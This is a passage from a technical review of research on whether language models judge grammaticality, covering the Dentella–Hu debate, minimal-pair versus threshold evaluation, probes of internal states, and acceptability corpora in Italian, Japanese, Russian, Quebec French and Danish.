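The two sides argued the point in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) tested three OpenAI models on 80 sentences, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical examples of each of eight phenomena. The researchers asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence. The models were right 57.2% of the time, where guessing would yield 50%.

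The models answered "yes" 74.7% of the time, although half of the sentences were ungrammatical. The most extreme model, text-davinci-003, answered "yes" 89.1% of the time and was right 55.6% of the time, which implies that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and about five-sixths of the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues estimated an 18–26% chance that a model's answer would differ from its previous answer about the same sentence. Eighty native speakers who answered the same question were more accurate and more consistent, and the researchers concluded that such models were not ready to serve as theories of human language.

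Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means, as well as whether it knows English grammar. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities that two of the models assigned to the two sentences. The models' accuracy was at or near 100% on every phenomenon except center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. One ungrammatical example begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" and ends by saying that the trophy was stolen, without a verb such as "won" for what the athlete did with it. People also did badly on center embedding, with 47.1% accuracy.

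The letter also questioned some of the labels. Dentella and colleagues had counted singular "themselves" as an error, but some participants accepted it every time, which looks more like a difference in dialect than a lapse of attention. People also accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which are labelled ungrammatical, in 43% of their judgments.

Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the human participants, who had pressed C for correct and N for not correct. The models' bias towards answering "yes" disappeared in all but the oldest model. The two older models still did little better than chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often than people did.

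Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the letter used different standards for people and models. People had judged single sentences, while the models only had to rank two. If probability reflects grammaticality, they argued, some probability cutoff should separate the good sentences from the bad ones. The best cutoff they found classified only 58–60% of the letter's sentences correctly, about the same as the prompted answers. In a longer paper, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (2024), they repeated the analysis with 13 other models on the original sentences and on BLiMP, and the best cutoffs were right 55–61% of the time. They wrote that people can tell good sentences from bad without a comparison, so a model that needs one already differs from them.

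They are right that the tasks were different and that ranking is easier. But the failure of a cutoff on raw probability is weak evidence about grammar, because Lau and colleagues had already proved that no such cutoff can work for a whole language, whatever the model knows. No one supposes that people judge sentences that way either. Hu and colleagues later argued that a fair test has to suit whatever it is testing, citing the researcher Andrew Lampinen's example that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by its ability to solve a Rubik's cube.

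The reply also criticized how the letter coded the prompted answers. The letter had counted one model's response, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as a correct "C". This complaint is fair but changes little. Leivada and colleagues treated all such answers as wrong and found that people beat the two older models, which the letter had already described as near chance. They acknowledged that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better, and suggested that these newer models might have seen the test sentences online. That is possible, but it could hardly explain GPT-5.4's scores of over 90% on PoSH-Bench, which did not exist when Dentella and colleagues published their sentences. The low accuracy found in 2023 therefore applies to particular models and a particular prompt.

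They also object that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, so it makes no sense to ask which of two sentences is more grammatical. Millière answers in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) that the strength of a model's preference within a pair can still reveal graded knowledge that matches people's judgments. The evidence comes from the letter, where the lower a model's surprisal for a sentence relative to its partner, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

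These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover grammatical and ungrammatical sentences together. If a model merely ranks most pairs correctly, and people mostly accept the grammatical sentences and reject the ungrammatical ones, the data form two clusters, which is enough to produce a strong correlation. Only correlations within each cluster would show that the size of the model's preference matters.

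### Whether success on pairs is too lenient

Some linguists who use minimal pairs doubt that success on them shows much. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, call this criterion an "extremely lenient notion of success". A model passes even if it gives the grammatical sentence only a slightly higher probability than the ungrammatical one, and even if it gives the ungrammatical one a higher probability than many unrelated grammatical sentences.

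Roni Katzir, a co-author of the paper, has pressed a deeper objection since 2023, which is that people distinguish correct sentences from likely ones. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is correct but unlikely, while "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is incorrect but fairly likely. A language model outputs probabilities, which directly express only how likely a sentence is. Ziv and colleagues know of no reason to think that prompting a model reveals any separate notion of correctness it might have.

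They still use minimal pairs, because failing a lenient test is more informative than passing it. One of their contrasts involves a parasitic gap, a missing phrase that is acceptable only because there is another one later in the sentence:

- Acceptable: "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon."
- Unacceptable: "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon."

The test compares the probabilities of "soon" and "you" after "annoy". Ziv and colleagues ran it, along with tests of two related constructions, on eight models trained on 8.6 million to about 9 trillion tokens. Every model except Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which had the most training text, gave the wrong continuation a higher probability in the vast majority of cases. Ziv and colleagues conclude that results from the smaller models do not support the idea that a learner without built-in knowledge of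 grammar could acquire these rules from a child's experience.

But these failures are not clear evidence of ignorance either. The two sentences differ in the word the test measures, and "you" follows "annoy" far more often than "soon" does. A model could be sensitive to the gap and still prefer "you". PoSH-Bench avoids contrasting "want to" with "wanna" for this reason. A test can therefore be lenient because it ignores the size of the margin and also harsh because it doesn't control for word frequency.

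The Acceptability Delta Criterion is stricter because it requires the model's margin to match people's, but it does not answer Katzir's objection. Even if the margins matched, the model's scores would still be likelihoods. Answering the objection requires an account of how grammaticality affects likelihood, or evidence of a separate signal for grammaticality inside the model.

### Probability as a product of message and grammar

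Three of the letter's five authors, with two others, have provided an account of this kind. In their paper on string probability, Hu and colleagues start from how a sentence gets into a text. A writer first has a message to express and then expresses it, usually grammatically but occasionally with an error. A string's probability is therefore a sum over every message m the writer might have had, and over whether the writer expressed it correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

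P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The derivation relies on six assumptions, which in plain terms are:

- Each message has exactly one grammatical sentence, and each grammatical sentence has one message. To make this workable, a "message" includes choices of wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as different messages.
- Errors are rare. Their probability is ε, a small number.
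- The probability of an error varies much less from message to message than the probability of the message does.
- A sentence is not surrounded by similar sentences whose messages are far more probable than its own.
- Messages that would take several errors to turn into a given string are not so probable that they make up for the extra errors.
- In a minimal pair, the messages one error away from the bad sentence have a total probability that is roughly a fixed multiple of the probability of the intended message.

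Consider a grammatical sentence s with the message m. Almost all of its probability comes from people who mean m and express it correctly, so P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m). Since ε is small,

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

An ungrammatical string s′ can arise only through an error. If a writer can make K different errors, each has a probability of ε/K. Cases that require two or more errors are rare enough to ignore, which leaves

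P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) × P(M₁)

where P(M₁) is the total probability of all the messages one error away from s′. By the last assumption, P(M₁) is a constant multiple of P(m), so the bad sentence's log-probability is that of the message plus a constant:

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

where A = P(M₁) ÷ [K × P(m)]. Subtracting one log-probability from the other eliminates the message:

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log ε − log A

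Suppose writers make an error in one sentence in 100, there are 20 equally likely errors, and only one message could plausibly have produced either sentence in the pair. The ungrammatical sentence is then about 2,000 times less probable than the grammatical one, a difference of 7.6 in natural-log probability, regardless of what the sentences are about.

If the two sentences in a pair express different messages, their probabilities can differ because people express one message more often than the other. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but people write about an unnamed "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. A model that gives the second sentence the higher probability may still have learned how reflexive pronouns work.

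The assumptions are also less likely to hold for some constructions than for others. Hu and colleagues note that the third assumption might fail for sentences with three levels of center embedding, because writers probably make more errors when they try to express such messages. Center embedding was the only phenomenon on which the models in the 2024 letter did badly. If people often drop a verb from these sentences, the version with the missing verb may be the more likely one, and a model that prefers it has accurately learned how people write.

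### Why good pairs can have a poor AUC

Two pairs are enough to show how the puzzle arises. Suppose a model gives four sentences these log-probabilities:

| | Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | −20 | −26 | 6 |
| Second pair | −35 | −41 | 6 |

The acceptable sentence scores higher in both pairs, so pair accuracy is 100%. The AUC compares each acceptable sentence with each unacceptable one. The acceptable sentence at −20 scores higher than both unacceptable sentences, at −26 and −41. The acceptable sentence at −35 scores higher than the one at −41 but lower than the one at −26. The acceptable sentence scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75.

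No cutoff separates the acceptable sentences from the unacceptable ones. Any cutoff low enough to pass the acceptable sentence at −35 also passes the unacceptable one at −26. The best cutoff classifies three of the four sentences correctly.

According to Hu and colleagues, the model makes each unacceptable sentence about 400 times (e⁶) less probable than its acceptable partner. But the message of the first pair is more than 3 million times (e¹⁵) as probable as that of the second, so message affects the sentences' probabilities far more than grammar does.

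A larger collection can do worse. Suppose that the log-probabilities of messages follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and that every error costs the same amount, c. Then

AUC = Φ(c ÷ (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is again the share of a normal curve that lies below x. With c = 6 and σ = 15, the AUC is only 0.61, although the model ranks every pair correctly. The AUC rises if the errors become more costly or the messages less varied.

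This is also why correcting for length and word frequency can help, since it removes some of the variation unrelated to grammar. If the sentences in the first pair have four tokens each and those in the second have seven, the averages per token are −5.0 and −6.5 for the first pair and −5.0 and about −5.9 for the second. A cutoff of −5.5 then classifies all four correctly. Dividing by length works less well on real sentences, because it doesn't correct for most differences in meaning.

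Hu and colleagues also point out that models hardly ever produce ungrammatical sentences, yet their probabilities separate good sentences from bad ones poorly. The account helps explain this oddity too. The total probability of all ungrammatical strings is only about ε, so a model that picks sentences according to their probability will seldom produce an error, even though some individual errors are more probable than a vast number of rare grammatical sentences.

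### Three predictions and their results

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, using two models for each language.

The first prediction is that the log-probabilities of the good and bad sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, since both depend on the same message. This correlation should be weaker in pairs whose messages differ more. The researchers measured that difference by using another model to represent each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers and calculating the distance between the two lists. The correlations were strong in every dataset and generally weakened as the distance grew.

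This result rules out the view that probability reflects grammaticality alone, because on that view all ungrammatical sentences would have roughly the same very low probability. It is only weak evidence for the account over other rivals. The sentences in each pair share most of their words and are usually about the same length, so even a model that only counted words would give them correlated probabilities.

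According to the second prediction, the model's margin on a pair should correlate with people's. Hu and colleagues assume that a sentence's acceptability depends on how plausible its message is and on the cost of any errors, E. With weights W₁ and W₂ for the two,

- acceptability of the good sentence ≈ W₁ × log P(m)
- acceptability of the bad sentence ≈ W₁ × log P(m) − W₂ × E

The difference in acceptability is W₂ × E and the difference in log-probability is E, so the two should correlate. Here too, the correlation should weaken when the messages differ, because the first term no longer cancels.

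They tested this on English pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* and Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook, for which other researchers had already collected ratings on a seven-point scale. The margins correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation was generally weaker for pairs with less similar meanings. In Chinese, it did not clearly weaken, so this part of the prediction failed. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in similarity, that Chinese speakers' judgments may reflect slightly different factors, or that the model they used to measure meaning was worse in Chinese.

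The Chinese data were unlikely to settle the matter because the sample was so small. Hu and colleagues used only the three-quarters of the 213 pairs whose two sentences were most alike in wording, or about 160. Dividing these into ten groups by similarity of meaning leaves about 16 in each. A correlation based on 16 pairs has a margin of error of roughly 0.5 in either direction, so a real decline could easily go unnoticed.

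The second prediction also requires E to vary between pairs, and the derivation leaves that variation out. A minimal pair contains exactly one error by definition, and the account assumes that every single error lowers a sentence's probability by about the same amount. If the amount were exactly the same, E would be constant and could not correlate with anything. The correlation that Hu and colleagues found must come from some errors being less likely and more objectionable than others, or from pairs with more than one error.

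The third prediction is that probability may separate good sentences from bad ones poorly when they are pooled. The English models got about 80% of pairs right, but none of five ways of scoring a sentence produced an AUC above 0.75 (see the section on single sentences).

This is a weak test, because on this account separation may be poor but need not be. Any AUC above 0.5 would have been consistent with the account for pooled minimal pairs, and even a lower one would have been for unmatched sentences. The account also makes the sharper prediction that better models should have higher AUCs, because they assign lower probability to errors. Wang and colleagues' figures don't support this prediction. On BLiMP, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had no higher an AUC than the one with 1 billion, though its pair accuracy was no higher either.

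The account shows that Leivada and colleagues were wrong to infer a lack of grammatical knowledge from the lack of a threshold, because a model with perfect knowledge could produce the same overlap. High pair accuracy, however, does not show that a model has learned grammatical rules. A model may assign an error a low probability because it has learned a rule or because those words seldom appeared together in its training text, and comparing probabilities does not distinguish the two cases. Leivada and colleagues made this point when they suggested that models may assign higher probabilities to well-formed sentences because the training text contains more of them.

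### Reading grammaticality from a model's internal states

Ziv and colleagues accept that research on models' inner workings might one day uncover a notion of correctness that isn't visible in their probabilities. Two studies from 2026 used probes to look for one.

Wang and colleagues trained their probe on English sentences and artificially damaged copies of them. To check the training data, they had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 of the damaged sentences, and it classified about 94% as unacceptable. The table compares the probe with average log-probability on three English datasets, giving the range of scores across six models.

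| | Log-probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pair accuracy | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.69 |

The probe's advantage on BLiMP was larger for pooled sentences than for pairs. This is what we would expect from Hu and colleagues' account if the probe ignores much of the message. The two sentences in a pair share a message, so its effect already cancels when they are compared, and the probe gains little by ignoring it.

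Results varied much more between phenomena than the averages show. On polarity items such as "ever", the probe was 12 to 23 percentage points more accurate than log-probability. It also did better on argument structure in all six models. On ellipsis it did worse in all six, by 6 to 16 points. This may be because the probe had learned to treat missing words as damage, and even acceptable sentences with ellipsis have missing words.

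Wang and colleagues checked whether the probe was merely detecting strange sentences by testing it on pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", in which both sentences are grammatical but one is more plausible. The probe was substantially worse than log-probability at picking the more plausible sentence. This is the desired result, since a measure of grammaticality should not depend on plausibility.

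The probe's scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with log-probability (0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA), and adding log-probability as an input did not consistently improve the probe. The internal states do contain information about probability, since a second probe that predicted a sentence's average log-probability from its last token's state explained 51–68% of the variation. The first probe evidently made limited use of this available information.

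### Results in other languages

If the probe had learned only facts about English, it should be useless in other languages. Wang and colleagues tested the English-trained probe on six other languages without further training, using the four Llama and Gemma models. The table gives results for the larger model in each family, with log-probability before the slash and the probe after it.

| | Llama, 8 billion | Gemma, 9 billion |
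|---|---|---|
| Swedish, AUC | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.66 / 0.83 |
| Dutch, AUC | 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.73 |
| Italian, AUC | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.70 |
| Russian, AUC | 0.46 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.65 |
| Japanese, AUC | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.70 |
| Chinese, AUC | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.67 |
| Dutch, pair accuracy | 84% / 77% | 86% / 84% |
| Chinese, pair accuracy | 65% / 69% | 62% / 75% |

The probe had a higher AUC than log-probability in every language, even Japanese and Chinese, which are very unlike English, except that the two methods tied in Japanese with the smallest model. In Russian, log-probability did worse than chance, so the unacceptable sentences tended to be more probable than the acceptable ones. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' account if the unacceptable sentences happen to express more common messages.

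The exception is Dutch pairs, on which log-probability was 2 to 9 points more accurate than the probe in all four models. Yet the probe did better when Wang and colleagues pooled the same Dutch sentences. A tester therefore has good reason to train a probe for unmatched sentences but may not need one for well-matched pairs. This is not a general rule, since the probe was also more accurate on the Chinese pairs.

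Probes trained on languages other than English transferred less well. With the smallest Llama model, their AUCs on languages they weren't trained on ranged from 0.49 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates how the models represent all languages, because most of the models' training text is English. But they trained each of these probes on its own language's acceptability dataset and the English probe on a large set of damaged sentences, so the difference could come from the training data as well as from the language.

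### Separating grammaticality from other properties

A probe might succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies grammaticality, such as high probability or a sensible meaning. Li and Kim designed their study, which appeared in July 2026, to rule out such explanations. They examined 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, using a probe with almost no capacity to learn anything complicated. They average the internal states of the grammatical sentences (μ₁) and those of the ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and take the difference:

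θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe uses a single direction, θ, in the space of the model's internal states. It classifies a new sentence as grammatical if θ · x > 0, where x is the model's state for that sentence minus the overall average state. A positive value means that x points toward the grammatical side.

In the first experiment, they calculated θ from LI-Adger's varied examples and tested it on BLiMP. The probe succeeded on 13% of the 67 paradigms in the smallest model and 94% in the largest. Success meant doing significantly better than a probe with shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. This is a lenient criterion, since an accuracy of about 55% can meet it. In a later experiment, average accuracy on English was 66.6% in the five models with the strongest signals.

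A second experiment tested the probes at different points in the sentence. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error is at "likes". The probes detected nothing at the word before the error, as they should. They detected a difference at the error and at the final punctuation mark in all 25 models. A probe fitted to one phenomenon, such as agreement, often worked on others, though less accurately.

Li and Kim then dealt with the rival explanations one at a time:

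- **Probability.** They calculated θ from grammatical sentences that were among the least probable 20% and ungrammatical sentences that were among the most probable 20%. If the probe were really detecting probability, it should now fail on ordinary sentences. Instead, its accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +6.1 points, depending on the model.
- **Plausibility.** They fitted probes on SCaMP's plausible sentences and tested them on its implausible ones. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on average.
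- **Other influences on acceptability.** They fitted probes to tell true sentences from false ones, plausible events from implausible ones, and vivid descriptions from dull ones. About 11% of these succeeded on grammaticality, compared with about 56% of the probes fitted on grammar itself.

Since 11% is more than nothing, the grammar probes and the others must share part of their signal. To remove the shared part, Li and Kim took the direction φ of the other property and subtracted its contribution from θ:

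θ_new = θ − [(θ · φ) ÷ (φ · φ)] × φ

The new direction is at right angles to φ, so it contains none of the other property as φ measures it. The probes worked almost as well as before. When the researchers instead subtracted the average direction of other grammar probes, the signal disappeared, which confirms that the procedure can remove a signal. They conclude that the original direction reflects both grammaticality and general acceptability, but mostly grammaticality.

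The probe might still be detecting unexpected words rather than representing grammaticality, because the test for probability used the probability of the whole sentence, which depends mostly on length and message. An ungrammatical sentence can be highly probable overall and still contain one word that is very unexpected in its position, so a probe that detected such words would pass the test. The plausibility results are some evidence against this explanation, because implausible sentences also contain unexpected words, but matching sentences for their most surprising word would test it more directly.

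Li and Kim also applied English probes to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese in their five best models. In the Llama models, these probes succeeded almost as often as probes fitted on the language itself, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they succeeded much less often. Some models therefore develop a signal shared across languages, while others largely don't.

### Whether the model uses the signal

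A probe shows that information is present in a form that a simple formula can extract, but the model itself may not use it. When the model predicts the next word, its later layers may use the direction the probe found or something else that happens to correlate with it. Wang and colleagues found that even probes restricted to small, randomly chosen sets of neurons did fairly well, so the signal is spread widely through the model and is easy to find whether or not it has any effect.

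The probe and string probability succeed on different phenomena, which gives some reason to doubt that the model relies fully on the probe's signal when it predicts words. If it did, one might expect its probabilities to detect an error whenever the probe does. Li and Kim infer that some of the grammatical information in a model's states never reaches its output, so tests based on probability can underestimate what the model represents. The difference could also mean that the model has little use for some of that information.

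A model might need such a signal for purposes other than choosing grammatical words. Li and Kim mention a hypothesis that models represent whether statements are true because false statements tend to occur near other false statements. Grammatical errors may cluster in the same way, for example in the writing of people learning English. If so, a model would predict the next sentence better if it kept track of whether the last one was grammatical. They also point out that the training text may include linguistics papers and language lessons that discuss ungrammatical sentences. They don't know whether either explanation is right, but the first could be tested on models with public training data.

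To find out whether a model uses the signal, researchers would have to change it and see what happens. They could remove the direction θ from the model's internal states as it processes a minimal pair. If pair accuracy then fell toward 50% while the model's other abilities remained intact, its preferences must have depended on that direction. They could also push the states toward the ungrammatical side and check whether the model assigns higher probability to errors. Other researchers already steer models by adding directions calculated in the same way as θ. The subtraction in Li and Kim's study changed only the probe, not the model, and they leave the causal connection between the signal and the model's knowledge of sentence structure to future work.

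Li and Kim cite studies of individual phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, that trace a model's preference for the grammatical sentence to a small number of its units. These studies come closer to showing that a model uses grammatical information, but each concerns only one rule. It is still unknown whether a general signal of grammaticality contributes to those preferences. Li and Kim believe their work establishes that neural networks can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The strongest models' average accuracy of about two-thirds reasonably supports that claim, but it doesn't show that they know any particular rule.

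## Building acceptability corpora in other languages

Other researchers had built counterparts to CoLA in languages such as Italian and Russian, so Wang and colleagues could try their English-trained probe on those languages. Most results on these corpora are MCCs. The corpora differ mainly in where their unacceptable sentences come from, which affects what a score can show.

### Linguistics publications

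ItaCoLA (Trotta, Guarasci and colleagues, 2021, *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus*) follows CoLA closely. It contains 9,722 sentences from 12 Italian works on linguistics, with the original authors' judgments. Trotta and colleagues copied the examples by hand because most of the books had no accessible digital version. For example, "Questa donna mi ha colpito" ("This woman has impressed me") becomes unacceptable when the plural "hanno" replaces "ha". In ItaCoLA, 84.5% of the sentences are acceptable, compared with 70.5% in CoLA. One textbook supplied 754 sentences, of which only about 17 are unacceptable.

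ItaCoLA excludes Italian translations of foreign examples because each language has its own syntax, which makes the acceptability of a translated example hard to judge. It also excludes sentences with very convoluted syntax and many nested clauses. Excluding these sentences probably made the labels more reliable, but linguists use them to study long-distance dependencies, so ItaCoLA tests such dependencies less thoroughly than it could have with the same sources.

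An Italian BERT model fine-tuned on ItaCoLA had an average MCC of 0.603 on new sentences from the same sources, but 0.198 on AcComplIt, a separate Italian dataset with ratings from ordinary speakers. The cause of the drop is unclear because several things changed at once. AcComplIt's sentences are longer, and many come from templates. Trotta and colleagues also counted sentences with an average rating of 3.5 or more as acceptable, although the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale is 4. They don't report checking ItaCoLA's labels against native speakers' judgments, so there is no human score to compare with the model's 0.603.

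*JCoLA* (Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki, 2023) is a Japanese acceptability corpus of 10,020 sentences, 82.0% of them acceptable. The 8,649 sentences from textbooks and handbooks are for training and ordinary testing. The other 1,371 come from 26 articles in the *Journal of East Asian Linguistics* and are only for evaluation, to test whether a model that has learned from simple examples can handle the subtler ones in research papers.

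They sorted the journal sentences into 12 phenomena, from argument structure (545 sentences) to control and raising (11). Some of these have no close English equivalent. In the following pair, the verb has an honorific form, which requires a subject of high social status:

- Acceptable: "Ito-sensei-ga Mary-o o-home-ni-nat-ta" ("Professor Ito praised Mary")
- Unacceptable: "Mary-ga Ito-sensei-o o-home-ni-nat-ta" ("Mary praised Professor Ito")

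Both English translations are fine, so nobody could have obtained this contrast by translating CoLA.

Crowd workers judged 200 of the textbook sentences and all 1,751 journal sentences originally in the corpus. On the textbook sentences, individual workers agreed with 75.9% of the labels, and the majority judgment agreed with 79.5%. Accepting every sentence would have matched about 83% of the labels. Someya and colleagues deleted the 380 journal sentences on which the majority disagreed with the label, so the majority agrees with all the remaining journal labels. The table gives the resulting MCCs.

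| | Textbook part | Journal part |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Individual people | 0.384 | 0.653 |
| Majority of people | 0.437 | 1.000 |

Someya and colleagues point out that several models beat individual people on the textbook sentences but none did on the journal sentences. They suggest that the models may not capture the complex phenomena studied in theoretical linguistics. But the best model scored higher on the journal sentences than on the textbook sentences. People overtook it only because their score rose much more, and the deletions must account for a good part of that rise. Before the deletions, the majority agreed with 78.3% of the journal labels (1,371 of 1,751), about the same as for the textbook sentences. A fair comparison would have filtered both sets of sentences or neither.

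The scores for separate phenomena are better evidence of difficulty. The models' average MCC was 0.599 on journal sentences with simple structures and 0.248 on the other phenomena. Someya and colleagues identify honorific agreement and negative polarity items as weak points, and suggest that the models struggle when the related words are far apart. The corpus has 105 sentences on agreement but only 12 on polarity items, divided between the development and test sets. Someya and colleagues dismissed the results for control and raising because 11 sentences were too few, so the result for polarity items is not much more reliable.

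Another option is to take the sentences from linguists but the labels from ordinary speakers. According to *DaLA* (Barmina, Norman and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese corpus CoLAC does this. Its labels therefore record acceptability more directly than CoLA's.

### Machine output

RuCoLA, a Russian corpus, contains both linguists' examples and mistakes made by text-generating software, which rarely resemble each other. It has 10,656 sentences with public labels and 2,789 with private labels. Beauchemin and Khoury (2025) explain in *QFrCoLA* that RuCoLA's out-of-domain sentences come from machine translation and paraphrasing systems, and that a person labelled them. Researchers can use the corpus to test whether a classifier trained on one kind of error can recognize the other, which would be useful for filtering generated text.

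In Beauchemin and Khoury's experiments, a Russian BERT classifier had an MCC of 0.352 on in-domain sentences and 0.379 on machine output, so what it had learned carried over, although it was not very accurate on either. Its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 66.8%, but only because a smaller share of the machine-generated sentences are acceptable (63.7%, compared with 74.6%). Labeling every in-domain sentence acceptable would have matched the classifier's accuracy on those sentences. The best MCC on machine output was 0.382, from a method that trains a second classifier on BERT's attention patterns.

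### Language guidance for the public

QFrCoLA is Beauchemin and Khoury's corpus of Quebec French. Its 25,153 sentences come from an online guide by the Office québécois de la langue française, the Quebec government's language office. The guide prints recommended sentences in green and incorrect ones in red, and the researchers used these colours as acceptability labels. Under these labels, 69.5% of the sentences are acceptable.

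These labels reflect prescriptive rules, and Beauchemin and Khoury call QFrCoLA normative. The corpus labels "rencontrer les besoins de l'enfant" incorrect because the phrase copies the English "meet the child's needs", and it rejects "s'est levé debout" (literally "stood up upright"). CoLA excludes violations of this kind. QFrCoLA also contains errors that CoLA would include, such as "Sa maison est neuf", where a masculine adjective describes a feminine noun. A classifier is supposed to reject both kinds of error, so its overall score mixes knowledge of grammar with knowledge of official advice.

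Scores for the four categories separate the two somewhat. The table shows the results for CamemBERT, a French masked model, after fine-tuning.

| Category | Sentences | Share acceptable | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 5,152 | 77.2% | 0.654 |
| Semantics | 5,442 | 73.0% | 0.620 |
| Morphology | 10,642 | 68.3% | 0.563 |
| Anglicisms | 3,917 | 57.2% | 0.506 |

CamemBERT did worst on anglicisms. Beauchemin and Khoury attribute this partly to the many anglicisms in its original training text. A model that has often seen anglicisms will have trouble learning to judge them unacceptable. However, anglicisms are also the smallest category, so the classifier had fewer examples to learn from.

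Because the task is hard for models, Beauchemin and Khoury conclude that it resembles ordinary acceptability judgment. But two tasks can be equally hard for a model for different reasons. The corpus would need judgments from Quebec speakers to show how often official advice matches what speakers find acceptable, and the researchers report none.

CamemBERT's MCC was 0.578 on the whole test set but only 0.286 on 2,675 further sentences from the Académie française, which gives similar advice in France. Beauchemin and Khoury attribute the drop to overfitting and to differences between Quebec French and the French used in France. The Académie's articles also concentrate on borrowed words, misused words and stretched meanings, so the mixture of errors was different.

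The researchers also tested several open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters without fine-tuning them. The MCCs were close to zero, even for Lucie, a model designed for French, and the researchers concluded that the models had not learned to judge Quebec French. But the same procedure gave MCCs between −0.04 and 0.07 on English CoLA, and Wang and colleagues' probes found a clear signal of acceptability in a Llama model of similar size. The procedure therefore probably failed to detect what the models had learned.

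### Learner errors and corrupted sentences

The Swedish corpus DaLAJ uses language learners' mistakes. According to Barmina and colleagues, its designers processed learners' sentences so that each has one error, and took correct sentences from textbooks. It has about 9,500 sentences, half of them acceptable. The Norwegian corpus NoCoLA also comes from learners' writing and has 144,867 sentences, 31.6% of them acceptable. In Beauchemin and Khoury's experiments, the best MCCs were 0.475 on DaLAJ and 0.589 on NoCoLA.

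These corpora test whether a model can detect errors that people really make, which matters for writing tools. They may provide little evidence about constructions that learners avoid. A learner who never attempts a complicated question, for example, will not produce an island violation.

Another way to get unacceptable sentences is to corrupt correct ones, which requires no language learners. ScaLA, which covers several languages, takes sentences from treebanks (collections of text with annotated syntax) and uses a program to remove a word or swap two words. Barmina and colleagues object that Danes do not typically make such errors and that nobody had measured how often the corrupted Danish sentences were still acceptable.

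Their alternative, DaLA, has 14 new types of error, along with ScaLA's two. They chose most of them from a list of common problems in Danish by the Danish Language Council and the Society for Danish Language and Literature. Examples include:

- confusing "ligge" (to lie) with "lægge" (to lay)
- confusing "nogen" with "nogle", two words for "some" or "any"
- using a subject pronoun instead of an object pronoun, or the reverse
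- choosing the wrong ending for words with suffixes containing "r"

A program introduces one error into each sentence. It starts with the error types that fit the fewest sentences, so that the common types don't use up those sentences. The standard version has 3,328 sentences, half of them acceptable.

Barmina and colleagues checked the labels with a Danish grammar checker, then had a native speaker with experience in linguistics examine sentences that the checker had not flagged as expected. They estimate that 95.7% of the corruptions make the sentence unacceptable, on average across the error types they checked, but only 80% of the genitive errors do. They did not measure how well a group of Danish speakers would do on the task.

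The table shows the MCCs of five of the ten models tested. The first two were fine-tuned classifiers, and the other three were given only a few examples in the prompt.

| Model | ScaLA | DaLA |
|---|---|---|
| DFM Sentence Encoder Large | 0.703 | 0.742 |
| RoBERTa-large from AI Sweden | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters, base version | 0.625 | 0.598 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 0.601 | 0.452 |
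| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.545 | 0.407 |

Nine of the ten models scored lower on DaLA, by 0.060 on average. The two Qwen3 models account for more than half of the total fall, and the other seven lost an average of only 0.037. Barmina and colleagues suggest that DaLA distinguishes strong models from weak ones better, and that reasoning models such as Qwen3 do especially badly. But Qwen3 was the only family of reasoning models in the experiment, so it might have done badly because it is weaker in Danish. The researchers also report that scores were similar in their first experiments, which used the default settings. They then trained the models for longer and increased the number of test runs for both datasets.

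DaLA's realistic errors also change what it measures. If native speakers often confuse two forms in writing, many of them would presumably not notice the error in a test. A model needs to know standard written Danish to do well, just as it needs to know official advice to do well on QFrCoLA. This is reasonable to test, but it is different from knowing whether a sentence sounds natural to native speakers.

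### Why labels may not survive translation

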